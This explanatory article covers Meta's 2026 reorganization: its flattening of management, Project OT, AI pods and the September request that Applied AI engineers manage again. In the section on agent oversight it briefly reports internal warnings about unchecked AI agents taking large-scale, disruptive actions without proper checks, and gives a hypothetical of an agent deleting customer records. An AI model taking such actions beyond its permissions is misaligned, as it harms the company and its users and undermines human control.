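# Meta's September 2026 request that AI staff become managers again

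## What Meta asked its AI staff in September 2026

In September 2026 Business Insider reported that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had begun asking some staff in its Applied AI division whether they would like to go back to being managers. Meta had created the engineering division in March 2026 to help improve its AI models. Those asked were working as individual contributors, the technology industry's term for employees who have nobody reporting to them. Tronco (2026) retold the story for Fortune, with some added background, in *Mark Zuckerberg's Meta bet that AI would shrink its management ranks*. The move was reportedly voluntary and part of a recent internal reorganization, and some people in the division had been managers before they became individual contributors.

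The request stood out because Meta had been removing managers since 2023 and had started Applied AI with up to 50 people per manager. Tronco called it a "partial reversal" of that policy. "Partial" seems right, since the request covered only some employees in one division, and nothing in the coverage suggests that Meta was giving up on having few managers elsewhere.

A manager has formal authority over other employees, including their goals, performance ratings and careers. An individual contributor at Meta, as Fortune (2023) described the job, manages nobody and concentrates on tasks such as coding, design and research. Individual contributors are not necessarily junior, since Meta was asking directors as well as managers to move into the role in 2023.

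Span of control is the number of people who report directly to one manager, usually written as a ratio such as 50:1. *Meta's new AI team has 50 engineers per boss* (Zillman, 2026) gives 25:1 as the usual outer limit.

Flattening means removing layers of management, so that each remaining manager has more direct reports. If each manager has ten reports, 1,000 engineers need 100 managers, who need ten managers of their own, who need one more at the top, for a total of 111 managers in three layers. With fifty reports each, the same engineers need 20 managers and one person above them, for a total of 21 managers in two layers. The other 90 managers either leave or become individual contributors. As Zillman explains it, the case for flattening is that decisions go through fewer people and managers are closer to the work and to customers. A flattened company can therefore have many former managers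 working as engineers, and Meta could turn to such people in September.

### Where the story comes from

Tronco's article, published on 12 September, credits the news to Business Insider, which based its report on four people familiar with the matter. Tronco does not name them. Meta did not immediately respond to Fortune's request for comment. TechRadar had run the story a day earlier as Hale's *Meta is begging some employees to step up and become managers again* (2026). The financial news wire dpa-AFX also carried it, as *Meta Asks Some AI Employees To Become Managers Again In New Reorganization* (2026), a headline that closely follows the wording of the Business Insider story.

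None of these later accounts shows signs of separate reporting, so the news in all of them appears to come from the same four people.

The claim rests on four sources, a respectable number for a staffing matter inside one division, and employees can easily know first-hand whether anyone asked them or their colleagues to manage again. Business Insider also seems to have had good contacts in the division from early on. Jungco (2026) reports in *Meta Builds New AI ‘Data Engine’ Teams to Train Smarter Models* that employees told Business Insider in March that Applied AI could have up to 50 individual contributors per manager. Zillman took the same ratio from the Wall Street Journal. Outsiders cannot tell whether the four people received the request themselves, helped to make it, or heard about it from others.

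Meta's silence is little evidence of whether the report is true, since in April a spokesperson declined to comment on a memo about the same division even though Reuters had already seen it. It seems fairly safe to conclude that the request happened, but its scale and purpose are less certain.

TechRadar's "begging" goes well beyond the reported facts, and the wire's "asks" is the better word. "Begging" implies that Meta was short of volunteers and had started to plead. Tronco reports that Meta asked some people a question and that they were free to say no. She mentions no refusals, repeated appeals or incentives.

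Fortune's headline, which describes Meta as "quietly rebuilding" its management ranks, is also overstated, though less obviously. Meta asked people whether they wanted management jobs, but Tronco's article does not describe anyone who had taken one. The line beneath the headline is more accurate: Meta was asking some engineers "whether they'd like to lead teams again."

The division's history is also a reason to treat the word "voluntary" with some caution. Maher Saba, the vice president who runs Applied AI, first invited volunteers to join it. A month later, he told staff in a memo that "the transfers aren't optional," according to Reuters' *Meta transfers top engineers into new AI tooling team* (2026). Nothing suggests that the request to managers also became mandatory, but "voluntary" describes only how things stood in early September.

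### What Applied AI does

The division's main job is to produce the material and tools that others at Meta need to train AI models. It works alongside Meta Superintelligence Labs, the research division that develops the company's most advanced models under Alexandr Wang, the former chief executive of Scale AI. Saba came from Reality Labs, another Meta division, and reports to the chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth. According to Jungco, who summarizes other outlets' reporting, Saba argued in the memo announcing Applied AI that good models need real-world data, feedback and evaluations ("evals"), which test what a model can and cannot do, as well as researchers and computing power.

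Saba planned two teams. One would build interfaces and tools. The other would carry out tasks, generate data and run evaluations, and pass the results to the people who train the models. Saba called the whole arrangement a "data engine."

In outline, such an engine works as a loop. An engineer writes a problem, such as a programming puzzle whose answer a computer can check, and the model tries to solve it. Researchers learn from its failures where it is weak, and the problems and good solutions become training material for the next version. The new model can solve the old problems, so the engineers need harder ones. The steady need for people who can write good problems helps explain why Meta moved experienced software engineers into work that does not directly produce anything for users.

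Tech Brew's *Meta’s move-fast-and-break-morale era* describes the division's staff producing coding puzzles and training data. Futurism's *The Grunt Work Will Continue Until Morale Improves*, which draws on reporting by Wired, mentions weekly assignments such as writing puzzles that test how reliable Meta's models are. Tronco describes the division's role more broadly, saying it connects AI research with finished products, trains models and speeds up their deployment. Both descriptions can be true, since a division of this size does more than one thing. The narrower one is more useful for understanding what its managers would manage, because many of their staff would be engineers who write problems for AI models.

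The division's size is a little uncertain, but the better estimate is 6,500 people, which Futurism gives, again citing Wired. Tronco writes that Meta reassigned roughly 7,000 employees to the unit, which appears to be a slip. Bloomberg's *Meta Moves 7,000 Workers Into AI Roles Ahead of Job Cuts* (2026) cites an internal memo in which Janelle Gale, Meta's chief people officer, said the 7,000 would go to several new groups. SiliconANGLE's *Meta shifts 7,000 employees into four new AI units* (2026) lists Applied AI as one of the four. The two numbers do not conflict, because Applied AI had already been drafting engineers in April, before the May transfers.

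Reuters also reported that Applied AI was to build tools and evaluations to speed up the development of AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks, such as changing code, with little human help. According to Reuters, Saba's long-term goal was for agents to do most of the work of building, testing and shipping Meta's products while human staff monitored them. The division's search for more managers in September was not a search for people to do this monitoring, though the two are easy to confuse.

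### What the coverage leaves out

The published accounts lack most of the facts that would show how much the request matters:

- how many people Meta asked, and how many of them had managed before
- how many accepted
- how many people would report to each new manager
- what happens to someone who declines

If Business Insider's sources supplied any of these figures, Tronco did not report them. The last item matters because the request is closer to an instruction than an offer if refusing might count against an engineer at the next performance rating.

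The article also does not give Meta's reason. Tronco writes that the decision points to the difficulty of balancing efficiency, fast AI development and workforce coordination. This interpretation is plausible, but Tronco, a journalist, does not attribute it to anyone at Meta.

Meta may simply have needed more managers. Tech Brew reported that Meta had proposed limiting managers to about 20 direct reports instead of 50, as one of several measures to lift morale. A division of 6,500 people needs about 130 first-line managers if each has 50 reports, and about 325 if each has 20. The limit alone would therefore create nearly 200 vacancies, and former managers already in the division would be the obvious people to ask.

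This explanation is inferred from arithmetic, not reported. The division may never have run at a full 50:1, and it may have shrunk by September, since Meta had let some of the reassigned workers look for other roles in the company. But if the explanation is roughly right, Meta was carrying out a decision it had made months earlier, and it was mostly the headlines that made the request look like a sudden reversal in September.

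No follow-up coverage that could settle some of these questions seems to have appeared by early December 2026, whether a count of new managers, a statement from Meta, or an account from anyone who took the job or turned it down. The lack of coverage is weak evidence of what happened, because newspapers rarely return to a staffing change in a single division. Meta may have appointed hundreds of managers, or a handful, without anyone writing about it.

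### Managing people, reviewing work, overseeing agents

In a company that uses AI heavily, "supervision" can mean three different jobs. Coverage of Meta's reorganization tends to conflate them, which causes much of the confusion about the September request.

People management means setting goals for staff, coaching them, rating them and settling their conflicts. For example, a manager tells an engineer her rating for the half-year and what she would need to do to be promoted. Meta's position is that this job belongs to humans. The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%* (2026) quotes the company's reply that performance ratings and promotions "were and are made by people, not AI".

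Work review means checking a piece of work before anyone uses it, whether a person or an AI wrote it. For example, an engineer might read a colleague's code change, notice that it would stop older phones from logging in, and send it back. The reviewer needs to understand the code but doesn't need any authority over the colleague. Meta calls a code change a "diff". Mann reports in *How Meta Plans to Close the Gap with Anthropic and OpenAI* that Saba asked engineers across the company to write at least one diff a week, as part of a push to get them using MetaCode, Meta's own AI coding agent. A diff goes through review before it takes effect, so every extra diff adds work for a reviewer.

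Agent oversight means deciding what AI agents may do, watching them act and stopping them when necessary. An engineer might let an agent edit test files but not delete customer records, get an alert if it tries to delete some anyway, and shut it down. The Next Web quotes an internal Meta post from April about unchecked agents performing "large-scale, disruptive actions that humans are unlikely to execute."

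One person can do people management, review and agent oversight in the same afternoon, and in a small team somebody probably does. The three jobs are worth distinguishing because the amount of each depends on something different. People management grows with the number of people. Review grows with the amount of work that needs checking, which can rise quickly when AI writes much of the code. Agent oversight depends on how many agents are running and how much they have permission to change. A manager with 50 engineers has 50 careers to look after whether or not those engineers use AI, but if they do, there may be several times as much code to review. So a company could have too few managers and plenty of reviewers, or the reverse, and adding people to one job would not necessarily relieve the other.

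Meta's own plans mixed the three. Project OT, short for "Organization Transformation", was the company's 2026 plan to hand much of its daily work to AI. According to the Reuters investigation *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026), Meta wanted small, "talent-dense" groups of employees to oversee virtual workers, which is agent oversight. The Next Web's account of the new structure also includes people management, with the heads of units overseeing 30 to 50 people each, helped by human-resources staff and "AI systems" that Meta declined to explain.

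In April, Reuters had described another variation in Reality Labs, where some teams had fewer managers, who kept track of large groups through AI-generated performance reports. These managers used AI to help supervise people, whereas Saba had in mind that people in Applied AI would supervise AI.

The September reports are about managing people. Tronco writes of "manager roles" and leading teams, and contrasts these with the work of individual contributors, who lead nobody. The dpa-AFX wire also describes individual contributors returning to management. TechRadar's subheading, "Meta wants more managers for its AI work", is looser, but it also refers to managing the people who do that work, which includes writing puzzles, producing data and running tests. A hurried reader could take it to mean managers for the AI.

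The new managers might well do some of the other jobs too. Engineering managers often read their team's code, and according to Fortune, Meta has spent the past year telling its managers to write code themselves. Some of their engineers may run agents every day. However, the reports do not describe any role for the new managers in approving code or controlling agents, and Saba's vision of humans monitoring machines should not be taken as evidence of one.

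This limits what one can infer from the request. It suggests that Meta thought the engineers who build and test its AI had too few managers. It isn't evidence that Meta had found its agents needed more human supervision, though the company's trouble with unchecked agents makes that explanation attractive. Whether Meta was right, and whether the shortage had anything to do with AI or would have arisen in any division with 50 people per manager, depends on how the company came to have so many people per manager.

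## How Meta removed managers between 2023 and May 2026

Meta began removing layers of management in early 2023, three years before it created Applied AI. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, publicly explained the 2023 cuts. Most of the information about 2026 comes from memos and planning documents that journalists saw and from unnamed employees who spoke to them. Meta confirmed parts of it only in August.

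### The 2023 "flattening"

Meta laid off 13% of its workforce in November 2022, its first major round of cuts. By February 2023 it was asking many managers and directors to become individual contributors or leave, a process it called "flattening", according to *Meta is 'flattening' its workforce* (Frier and Wagner, 2023). The Bloomberg article relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter, and Meta declined to comment. Senior managers would tell people individually over the following weeks, separately from the performance reviews then in progress. Some employees thought the company needed the change because some managers had only one or two direct reports and some teams competed to do similar things.

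Zuckerberg confirmed the policy in March 2023 in *Update on Meta's year of efficiency*, a message to employees that Meta also published. He gave two general aims: to make Meta a better technology company, and to improve its finances in a difficult period so that it could pay for its long-term plans. He also announced that Meta would cut about 10,000 more jobs and close about 5,000 open positions.

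He argued that each layer of management slows decisions and makes them more cautious, because every manager tends to review work and smooth it over before sending it up. Meta would therefore remove several layers and ask many managers to become individual contributors. Individual contributors would also report to managers at almost every level, so that news from the people doing the work would reach the top sooner.

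Zuckerberg generally did not want managers to have more than ten direct reports, since he still thought that managing each person was important. Many had far fewer, which he said had made sense while Meta was growing quickly, because new managers could learn on small teams and the company had spare capacity for new hires. With slower hiring, Meta could fill the teams up. If five managers have two engineers each, one of them can take all ten engineers, and the other four can go back to engineering or leave.

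Zuckerberg's 2023 argument for flattening did not depend on AI. It aimed to bring small teams up to a fairly ordinary size, and it left Meta with a limit on team size well below anything the company tried in 2026. Tronco describes the 2023 flattening as the same maneuver that Meta was selectively undoing in September 2026. The general direction was the same, but even the limit of about 20 reports that Meta later proposed for its unhappy AI staff is double what Zuckerberg thought sensible in 2023.

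It is unclear what happened to the management layers over the next two years. Meta grew again after the 2023 cuts, and it may well have added managers as it did. Gergely Orosz writes in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, that Meta rehired so many people in 2024 and 2025 that its headcount returned to the level of 2022. This is somewhat overstated, since Meta had more than 86,000 employees at the end of 2022 and 77,986 at the end of March 2026, a figure that Quartz (2026) takes from company filings.

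### Zuckerberg's January remarks and the 50:1 memo

On Meta's earnings call in January 2026, Zuckerberg told investors that the company was "elevating individual contributors and flattening teams" (LeadDev, *Meta's new AI unit takes flat management structures to the extreme*, 2026). He now gave AI as the reason, saying that with the new tools, one very talented person was starting to finish projects that had once needed a big team.

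This is a better argument for small project teams than for having fewer managers. If one engineer can do the work of five, a manager has less coordinating to do, but the engineer still needs goals, feedback and a performance rating. Zuckerberg conflated the two ideas in his remarks, and so did Meta in much of what it did over the following months.

Applied AI was the first clear case. Maher Saba described the division in a March internal memo seen by The Wall Street Journal. LeadDev, citing the Journal, gives the ratio as one manager for every 50 individual contributors. Jungco reports that employees who spoke to Business Insider put it at *up to* 50 per manager. If 50 was a maximum rather than the norm across the division, many teams could have been smaller. Neither Meta nor the press has published the actual average.

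Even so, the change from 2023 was large. At Zuckerberg's old limit of ten reports per manager, a division of 6,500 people would need at least 650 first-line managers, five times as many as at 50 reports per manager.

James Stanier, a technology executive at the software company Nordhealth, told LeadDev that questions and decisions can no longer go through the manager of such a team, because 50 people would be waiting for answers. He said each decision therefore needs a named owner close to the work, and people need to share information in writing so that it doesn't get stuck in meetings. The manager has to pick two or three critical matters to examine in depth and trust others with the rest. The coverage of Saba's memo does not mention whether Applied AI had any arrangements like these when it opened.

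### Builders, pod leads and org leads

Meta was also trying out small teams whose leaders were not quite managers. The earliest version seems to date from 2025, when the product executive Ime Archibong began a pilot with five pods. Each had two or three engineers and a designer working with AI tools, according to TechSpot's summary of a later Reuters investigation. The pods built prototypes in four-week sprints instead of following Meta's usual six-month planning cycle. In an internal post, Archibong compared this to the fast break in basketball, which lets a team take more shots.

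A larger trial followed in Reality Labs, the division that makes Meta's headsets and smart glasses. It covered about 1,000 people who build tools for developers. daily.dev, a news site for programmers, describes the leaked memo that set out three new titles:

- An *AI builder* does the work. Builders in the same pod have different specialties.
- An *AI pod lead* oversees one pod.
- An *AI org lead* supervises the pod leads and handles performance reviews and promotions, with support from AI systems.

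Of the three, only the org lead has the powers that usually define a manager. A pod lead can tell a builder what to work on this week, but the org lead decides the builder's rating and promotion, and presumably sees less of the builder's work. The AI support was probably meant to help by giving the org lead a summary of what each person had done.

Meta did not cut the group's size when it introduced the pods. The leaked memo promised that they would bring a "step change in engineering productivity and product quality." At least officially, the pods began as a way to get more work out of the same number of people. Project OT later combined them with a plan to reduce staff.

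### Project OT

Most of what is known about Project OT comes from Reuters. According to The Next Web, Reuters reporter Katie Paul drew on scores of internal documents, posts and recordings, and on interviews with more than 20 people. Other outlets have mostly repeated her findings.

The idea came partly from abroad. Alex Schultz, Meta's chief data officer, and Naomi Gleit, its head of product, visited Asia in 2025 and admired how startups there had organized themselves around AI, according to three people familiar with the trips. Meta executives also commissioned research on how AI startups were structured. Gleit told Reuters that practices in Meta's Singapore office had inspired some teams in the United States. She also said that many of the ideas had come from the bottom up, which fits Archibong's pilot better than the changes that followed it.

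In January 2026 Zuckerberg and his closest executives drew up the plan at their annual retreat, held at his compound in Hawaii. Under it, AI agents would take over much of the daily work of thousands of employees, while smaller groups of people oversaw the agents.

Executives worked through scenarios for how small each team could become. In some, many teams would shrink by as much as 60%. Meta would move some of the people removed to new units and lay off the others.

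Meta split the change into two waves, with layoffs in May and more restructuring in November. It would also close open positions and push out people it considered poor performers. One human-resources executive projected that the total would equal or exceed the roughly 25% cuts Meta had made three years earlier. A quarter of Meta's roughly 78,000 employees would have been about 19,500 people. The May layoffs cut about 8,000, so the projection implies that well over 10,000 more might have gone by the end of the year, though nobody at Meta seems to have settled on such a number.

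Meta's human-resources staff also built a tool to identify "Irreplaceable Talent" the company wanted to keep, including hypothetical "10X Performer" employees, TechSpot reports. People familiar with the planning said some of the savings from the job cuts would go toward large pay packages for top AI engineers.

An internal post called the "AI-Native Playbook" proposed replacing product teams of 10 to 20 specialists with pods of three to five people. Engineers, designers and product managers would all have the title "builder." The plan would also remove layers of middle management and use "agent-assisted analysis" to help set each day's priorities, which a middle manager might otherwise have done.

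The evidence for these claims varies, and some retellings describe it differently from the original reporting. Politis' *Inside Meta's Failed Plan to Replace Staff with AI* attributes the 60% figure to internal planning documents, but the original report, *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI*, attributes it to two people familiar with the project. Meta confirmed the figure, so it doesn't depend on their account alone.

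| Claim | What Reuters relied on | Meta's response |
|---|---|---|
| Small "talent-dense" groups would oversee AI workers | One planning document and three people | Confirmed that Project OT existed, and described it as a cost-cutting and team-design effort |
| Many teams could shrink by up to 60% | Two people | Confirmed as a scenario for certain teams |
| Total cuts could match or exceed about 25% | A document with one executive's projection | No specific response reported |
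| There would be two waves, in May and November | Planning documents | Confirmed |
| Zuckerberg called off planning for November | One document | Confirmed, and added that nobody had yet worked out the number of layoffs |

Meta said the 60% figure described possibilities for some teams and was never a target for the company. The exercise excluded several major units, but Meta declined to name the ones it included. Every scenario included the option of reassigning people instead of laying them off. "We didn't move forward with every scenario from the exercise," the company told Reuters.

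This is believable, since large companies do model outcomes they never choose, and the 10% cut in May was far smaller than the extreme case. But the scenarios came out of a plan that Zuckerberg had made with his top executives, and Meta had scheduled two waves of restructuring to carry it out. The leadership was evidently prepared to consider cuts of this size to particular teams. Orosz suspects that Meta was planning to lay off 30 to 40% of the whole company, but he presents this as a guess, and no document supports it.

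Orosz also connects the 60% to a slide that Reuters obtained, which compares "traditional" teams of 10 to 20 people with "AI-native" teams of three to five. The slide is good evidence of the team size Meta wanted, but weak evidence of how many people it meant to lose. The numbers match only loosely, since going from ten people to four is a 60% cut, but going from 20 to five is 75% and from ten to five is 50%. Smaller teams also don't have to mean fewer employees. Meta could split a team of 16 into four pods and keep everyone, much as it had kept everyone in the Reality Labs pilot.

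### The village approach

Pods of three to five people would normally need many managers. Under what Meta called the "village approach," one senior leader would instead oversee 30 to 50 people divided into pods, and a lead in each pod would run the daily work without formal management authority.

In an ordinary structure, a unit of 40 people would have had two to four teams of 10 to 20, each with at least one manager. It now has 8 to 13 pods of three to five people. More people lead a group than before, but only one of them is a manager.

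Pod leads took on some of the work of the managers Meta had removed. They had to decide who did what, notice when a colleague was stuck and settle small disagreements. The village head handled ratings, promotions and any problem that a pod lead lacked the authority to solve. One employee assigned to manage a pod pointed out in an internal post that the role came with no manager training and no access to the tools for rating staff.

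By June at least 11 units had adopted pods, including engineering and research teams. Reuters did not report how many units Meta has or how many people worked in those 11. It is also unclear whether Applied AI was one of them. Its 50:1 ratio is similar to that of a large village, but the reports on Saba's memo do not mention pod leads. If the division had none, its engineers had even less day-to-day leadership than colleagues elsewhere at Meta.

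### The May layoffs and transfers

Staff learned about the plan in pieces, mostly from the press. In March Reuters reported that Meta was preparing layoffs that could affect 20% or more of its workforce. Meta dismissed the report as "speculative," which was accurate only in the narrow sense that the company may not have fixed a number. Its leaders had been working on the restructuring since January. According to Politis' summary, a talking-points document also directed senior managers to tell their staff that roles would "evolve" because of AI. In April Reuters reported that Meta would cut 10% of staff on 20 May and more later in the year.

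On 18 May, Janelle Gale, the chief people officer, told employees in a memo seen by Bloomberg and Reuters that Meta was moving 7,000 of them into new AI groups. "Many orgs can operate with a flatter structure," Gale wrote, with small pods or "cohorts" that could move faster and have more ownership of their work. A Meta spokesperson declined to comment on the plan, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Meta reassigning 7,000 workers to AI roles amid layoffs*.

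Fox Business' *Meta shifts 7,000 workers into AI roles as layoffs, manager cuts loom* also quotes Gale's line that many leaders had "incorporated AI native design principles into their new org structures." Unit heads seem to have had some freedom in how far they applied these principles, which would explain why later reports describe managers with very large numbers of direct reports in some parts of Meta but not in others.

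Meta cut about 8,000 jobs, roughly 10% of its staff, on Wednesday 20 May. It also gave up plans to fill 6,000 open positions. Layoffs and transfers together affected about 15,000 people, or around a fifth of the workforce. Meta reported 75,472 employees at the end of June, only 3% fewer than three months earlier, but that figure still included the roughly 8,000 people who were leaving. Without them, the company had about 67,500.

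Tronco writes that the layoffs disproportionately affected managers, but gives no number or source. This is plausible because Meta had announced a flatter structure two days before. The loss of engineers would also have left some managers with too few people to manage. TechSpot reports that headcount in some engineering units had fallen by as much as 30% by the end of May. If a unit of 100 engineers with ten managers loses 30 engineers, it needs only seven managers to keep the same ratio, and fewer if each manager takes on more engineers.

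Some managers kept their jobs but lost their teams. IBTimes UK's *Managers Who Survived Meta's Massive AI Layoff Forced to Switch* describes a LinkedIn post by an engineering manager who had survived the layoffs and then learned they were being reassigned to an individual contributor role. The manager called this "suboptimal" and was looking for other jobs. One post is weak evidence for a headline about managers in general, but there is little doubt that Meta made such reassignments, because Business Insider's sources in September also described former managers working as individual contributors in Applied AI. It is unknown how many managers Meta moved this way.

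The same article reports that some teams went from about one manager for every eight employees to one for as many as 50. It attributes these numbers only to internal figures "shared in reports." The figure of 50 matches Saba's memo. The figure of eight has no identifiable source, but it is consistent with Meta's 2023 request that managers have no more than ten direct reports.

Becoming an individual contributor was not necessarily a demotion, because large American technology companies usually have parallel career tracks for engineers and managers, and a senior engineer can earn as much as a manager or more. But former managers lose formal authority, and IBTimes UK notes that the move can make it harder to return to leadership later. Meta's request in September gave them a way back into management that they might not otherwise have had.

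### How many of the 7,000 went to Applied AI

Gale wrote in the memo that the 7,000 would go to several groups, as Bloomberg reported, so Tronco is wrong to put them all in Applied AI. Canadian HR Reporter lists three other destinations:

- Agent Transformation Accelerator XFN, which, like Applied AI, was to develop agents that could do work then done by employees
- Central Analytics, which would measure productivity and provide analysis for agent development
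- Enterprise Solutions, about which Gale promised details later

Meta did not say how it divided the 7,000 people among the groups, as The Next Web's *Meta moves 7,000 people into AI roles* pointed out that week. *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* (Stan, 2026) also gives 6,500 as the size of Applied AI. Li Jia's article for the Chinese site Wallstreetcn reports about 6,500 engineers and product managers in the division and, separately, about 7,000 people whom Meta moved into new AI projects.

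Applied AI had taken volunteers in March and drafted engineers in April, and it is unclear whether Gale's 7,000 includes those people. If it includes all of them, most of the 7,000 went to Applied AI, leaving only about 500 for the other three groups. If it excludes them, the other groups received more.

For the question of managers the difference hardly matters, since at 50:1 another 500 people would need only ten more first-line managers.

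### The cancelled November wave

On the night of 19 May, a few hours before the layoffs began, Zuckerberg met senior executives and stopped the planning for cuts in November. The next day's cuts went ahead, and afterwards he wrote to staff that he did "not expect other company-wide layoffs this year" and that Meta needed to give them more stability. The Next Web points out that "company-wide" leaves room for cuts to individual teams, and the statement covers only 2026.

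Reuters could not establish why he changed course, but it reported three pressures on him at the time. Employees were in open revolt, internal data suggested that AI agents were not delivering the productivity gains Meta had hoped for, and some investors were asking what the company had gained from its spending. Any of these could have been enough to change his mind. Reuters claimed in its headline that the plan "imploded," which suggests a firmer link between these pressures and the decision than its reporting supports.

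The best-known internal figures on how much AI-written code turned into new features come from a June post, which cannot have influenced a decision in May, although executives may have seen similar data earlier. Warnings about reliability and about agents acting without proper checks had appeared on Meta's internal forums in March and April. In July Zuckerberg told employees that agent development had not accelerated as expected over at least the previous four months. That period includes May, but he was speaking in hindsight and may not have seen this as clearly at the time.

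The reason he gave, stability, suggests he was responding to the staff. But a chief executive would probably give that reason the day after laying off 8,000 people, whatever the real one was. Staff anger probably played some part, though how much it mattered compared with the disappointing technology is still guesswork.

Calling off the November wave did not restore any managers. The pods continued to spread, and Applied AI kept its 50:1 structure for the time being. In June, Zuckerberg told employees that Meta had noted their concerns about how many people each manager had to oversee and planned to scale the practice back, according to Katie Paul in *Zuckerberg says Meta made 'mistakes' in AI workforce shift*.

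## What staff and executives said about the new structure

Complaints about the reorganization had reached the press before Zuckerberg promised on 12 June 2026 to reduce the number of people under each manager. Over the summer, Meta's executives conceded that staff had reason to be unhappy, but they mostly stood by the changes. Nearly all the evidence comes from leaked recordings, internal posts and memos, and interviews with anonymous employees.

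### Complaints from Applied AI and the pods

The harshest complaints appeared the same day as Zuckerberg's memo, in WIRED's *‘Tell Him He’s a Piece of Shit’*. The title quotes someone who interrupted a livestream for Meta employees and asked the presenters to pass the message to an AI executive. Three current employees told WIRED that dissatisfaction in Applied AI was widespread. One compared the division to the gulag and said they had no purpose, barely interacted with anyone and just got tasks every week. Another said the puzzles were easy compared with their earlier software development work. Some people had to finish two a week. Engineers whom Meta selected for the division had to join it or leave the company, and some called themselves "draftees."

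None of the remarks WIRED quotes is about managers. The mention of isolation comes closest, since an engineer who shares a manager with 49 others probably doesn't hear from that manager often. But writing puzzles alone would also be isolating on a team of eight.

BenefitsPRO (2026) reports a complaint more clearly linked to management, that Meta moved some people to AI work without explaining how this would affect their careers. Managers normally explain such things, but it is hard for someone who has just taken on 50 strangers to do so. The managers may not have known either. In his memo, Zuckerberg described work in Applied AI as something talented people could do while Meta created other roles for them, which suggests that their next jobs did not exist yet.

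Three people are a tiny sample of a division of about 6,500, and people who agree to talk to a reporter are probably unhappier than average. The claim that "almost all" of the staff seemed unhappy is one employee's impression. It would be weak evidence on its own, but Meta's executives said similar things about the company as a whole.

The most specific complaint about the structure came from a pod lead without manager training, who wrote in an internal post about "not getting access to ratings & manager tools," according to TechSpot.

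A designer might spend two months rescuing a colleague's failing project. The pod lead would see this, but the unit head, who may have 40 people in ten pods, probably wouldn't. Since the lead cannot enter a rating, the designer's credit would depend on the lead telling the head about the work, and on how the head weighs it against what nine other leads say about their own people. The lack of training also matters because pod leads still have to tell people when their work isn't good enough, which many new managers find hard even with training.

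There is little reason to doubt the post's description of the job, which matches Meta's own "village approach," though one post is weak evidence of how pod leads felt in general. Meta's replies did not really address the pod lead's complaint that the person with the authority to judge staff was too far away. The company said that teams had tested different ways of becoming more agile and, as Arise News' *Meta’s AI Workforce Revolution Falters As Zuckerberg Scraps Second Layoff Wave* also records, that people, not AI, decided ratings and promotions.

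Employees also complained about their workload on the company's internal network. When Zuckerberg proposed a hackathon to bring the company together, one replied that people were covering "more work with less support" while colleagues were losing their jobs. Another wrote that a hackathon no longer felt possible alongside pod sprints. Both replies appear in IBTimes UK's *Mark Zuckerberg Orders Surviving Meta Staff to Have Fun*. "Support" here could mean managers or, just as easily, the colleagues who had left.

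### What the executives admitted

Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer in charge of the AI transformation, told employees in an internal chat on 2 June that morale was perhaps not the worst in his 20 years at the company, but "definitely up there." Four people on the call described his remarks to a reporter, according to Business Insider's *Meta CTO Andrew Bosworth Addresses Morale After Layoffs, AI Shift* (2026). The only worse period he could think of was the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which data from millions of Facebook users was used to target voters in the 2016 election. His assessment is more convincing than the same words from an unhappy engineer would be, because he had good reason to play the problem down.

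Zuckerberg sent the memo about managers ten days later. "We've made mistakes and will almost certainly make more," he wrote, according to Paul. In the published excerpts, he does not say which decisions were mistakes. He blamed the complexity of the changes and repeated his assurances from May about stability and layoffs.

Dunham (2026), in *‘We’ve made mistakes’*, places the memo's promise about managers directly after James Stanier's warning about bottlenecks at 50 employees per manager, and writes that Zuckerberg "acknowledged the issue." This slightly overstates what Zuckerberg acknowledged, which was that employees were worried about managers having so many reports. He may also have agreed that this slowed decisions, but there is no evidence of this in the reported text.

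In his own memo the following week, Bosworth went further, writing that the leadership had done "an atrocious job explaining the vision" behind the reorganization and had "undermined the trust" of employees. He was calling the explanation atrocious, though some headlines said he meant the reorganization. Tech Brew noted that the company largely stood by the reorganization. Apologizing for the communication is easier for an executive than apologizing for the decision, because it doesn't oblige anyone to undo the decision.

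Bosworth also conceded that the changes had shaken the management structure that gave staff stability. This is the closest any executive came to saying the new structure had done harm. The concession is ambiguous, because an engineer can lose stability when she shares a manager with 49 other people or when she has had three managers since January, and the second problem would exist even if each manager had only eight reports. Bosworth seems to have meant both. According to IBTimes UK's *'The Vibes Are Off'*, he promised to limit managers to roughly 20 direct reports and to move staff between teams less often during reorganizations.

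Maher Saba made the most practical concession, telling drafted staff in a post to the division that they could apply for other jobs at Meta. This largely reversed the rule WIRED had described days earlier. It did not guarantee anyone a new job, and there may have been few to apply for because Meta was closing open positions. TechSpot reports that Meta later let some people return to their former teams, but does not give a number.

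The discontent extended beyond Bosworth's organization. At a meeting for all Instagram employees, Chris Cox, the chief product officer, called the environment "brutal" and said he and other leaders needed to get back in touch with the company, according to a recording WIRED heard. The employees he addressed were still working on a product with about two billion users, and probably few of them were writing puzzles for AI models.

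### How Meta defended the changes

Executives argued that the need for speed justified the draft. Saba's switch from volunteers to draftees within about a month fits this, since it presumably means that too few people had volunteered. Speed might also explain why the division opened with so few managers, because choosing the 650 first-line managers that Zuckerberg's 2023 limit implied would have taken a while. Nobody at Meta seems to have given this reason publicly. Speed is a weaker excuse for explaining the move poorly, since telling people why they were moving and for how long would hardly have delayed it.

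Meta also pointed to results, saying that data from the division had helped train an AI model it released in July. This is probably true, because the division was set up to produce such data, and it is a fair answer to anyone who thought the puzzles were pointless. But Meta did not say how much the data helped, and the model's release does not show that Meta needed to draft people or give them so few managers. Volunteers on teams of 15 might have produced the same data, better data, or the same data three months later.

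Zuckerberg also defended the transfers in his June memo. He wrote that creating the new roles had let Meta shrink teams knowing it could move some people back if it had made mistakes. Some employees did later return to their former teams. For engineers, though, this meant that Applied AI was partly a reserve of people whom other teams might need again. People in that position have more questions than usual about their ratings and their next job, and the 50:1 ratio of staff to managers left them with very few managers to ask.

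### The limit of about 20 reports

The figure of 20 comes from Bosworth's memo. The reports on Zuckerberg's memo mention a plan to limit the number of employees per manager but don't specify the limit. Twenty would still be above the 7 to 15 employees per manager that companies have long considered normal (Fortune, 2026).

The limit affects both how many managers the division needs and how much time they have. The table assumes a division of 6,500 people in which every manager has the maximum number of reports and meets each one for half an hour a week.

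| Reports per manager | First-line managers needed | Hours of meetings per manager per week |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 130 | 25 |
| 20 | 325 | 10 |
| 10 | 650 | 5 |

Going from 50:1 to 20:1 takes 195 more first-line managers. If all of them came from within the division, about 3% of its people would produce less data or none. That is a small loss, which makes the original ratio harder to justify as a way of saving money.

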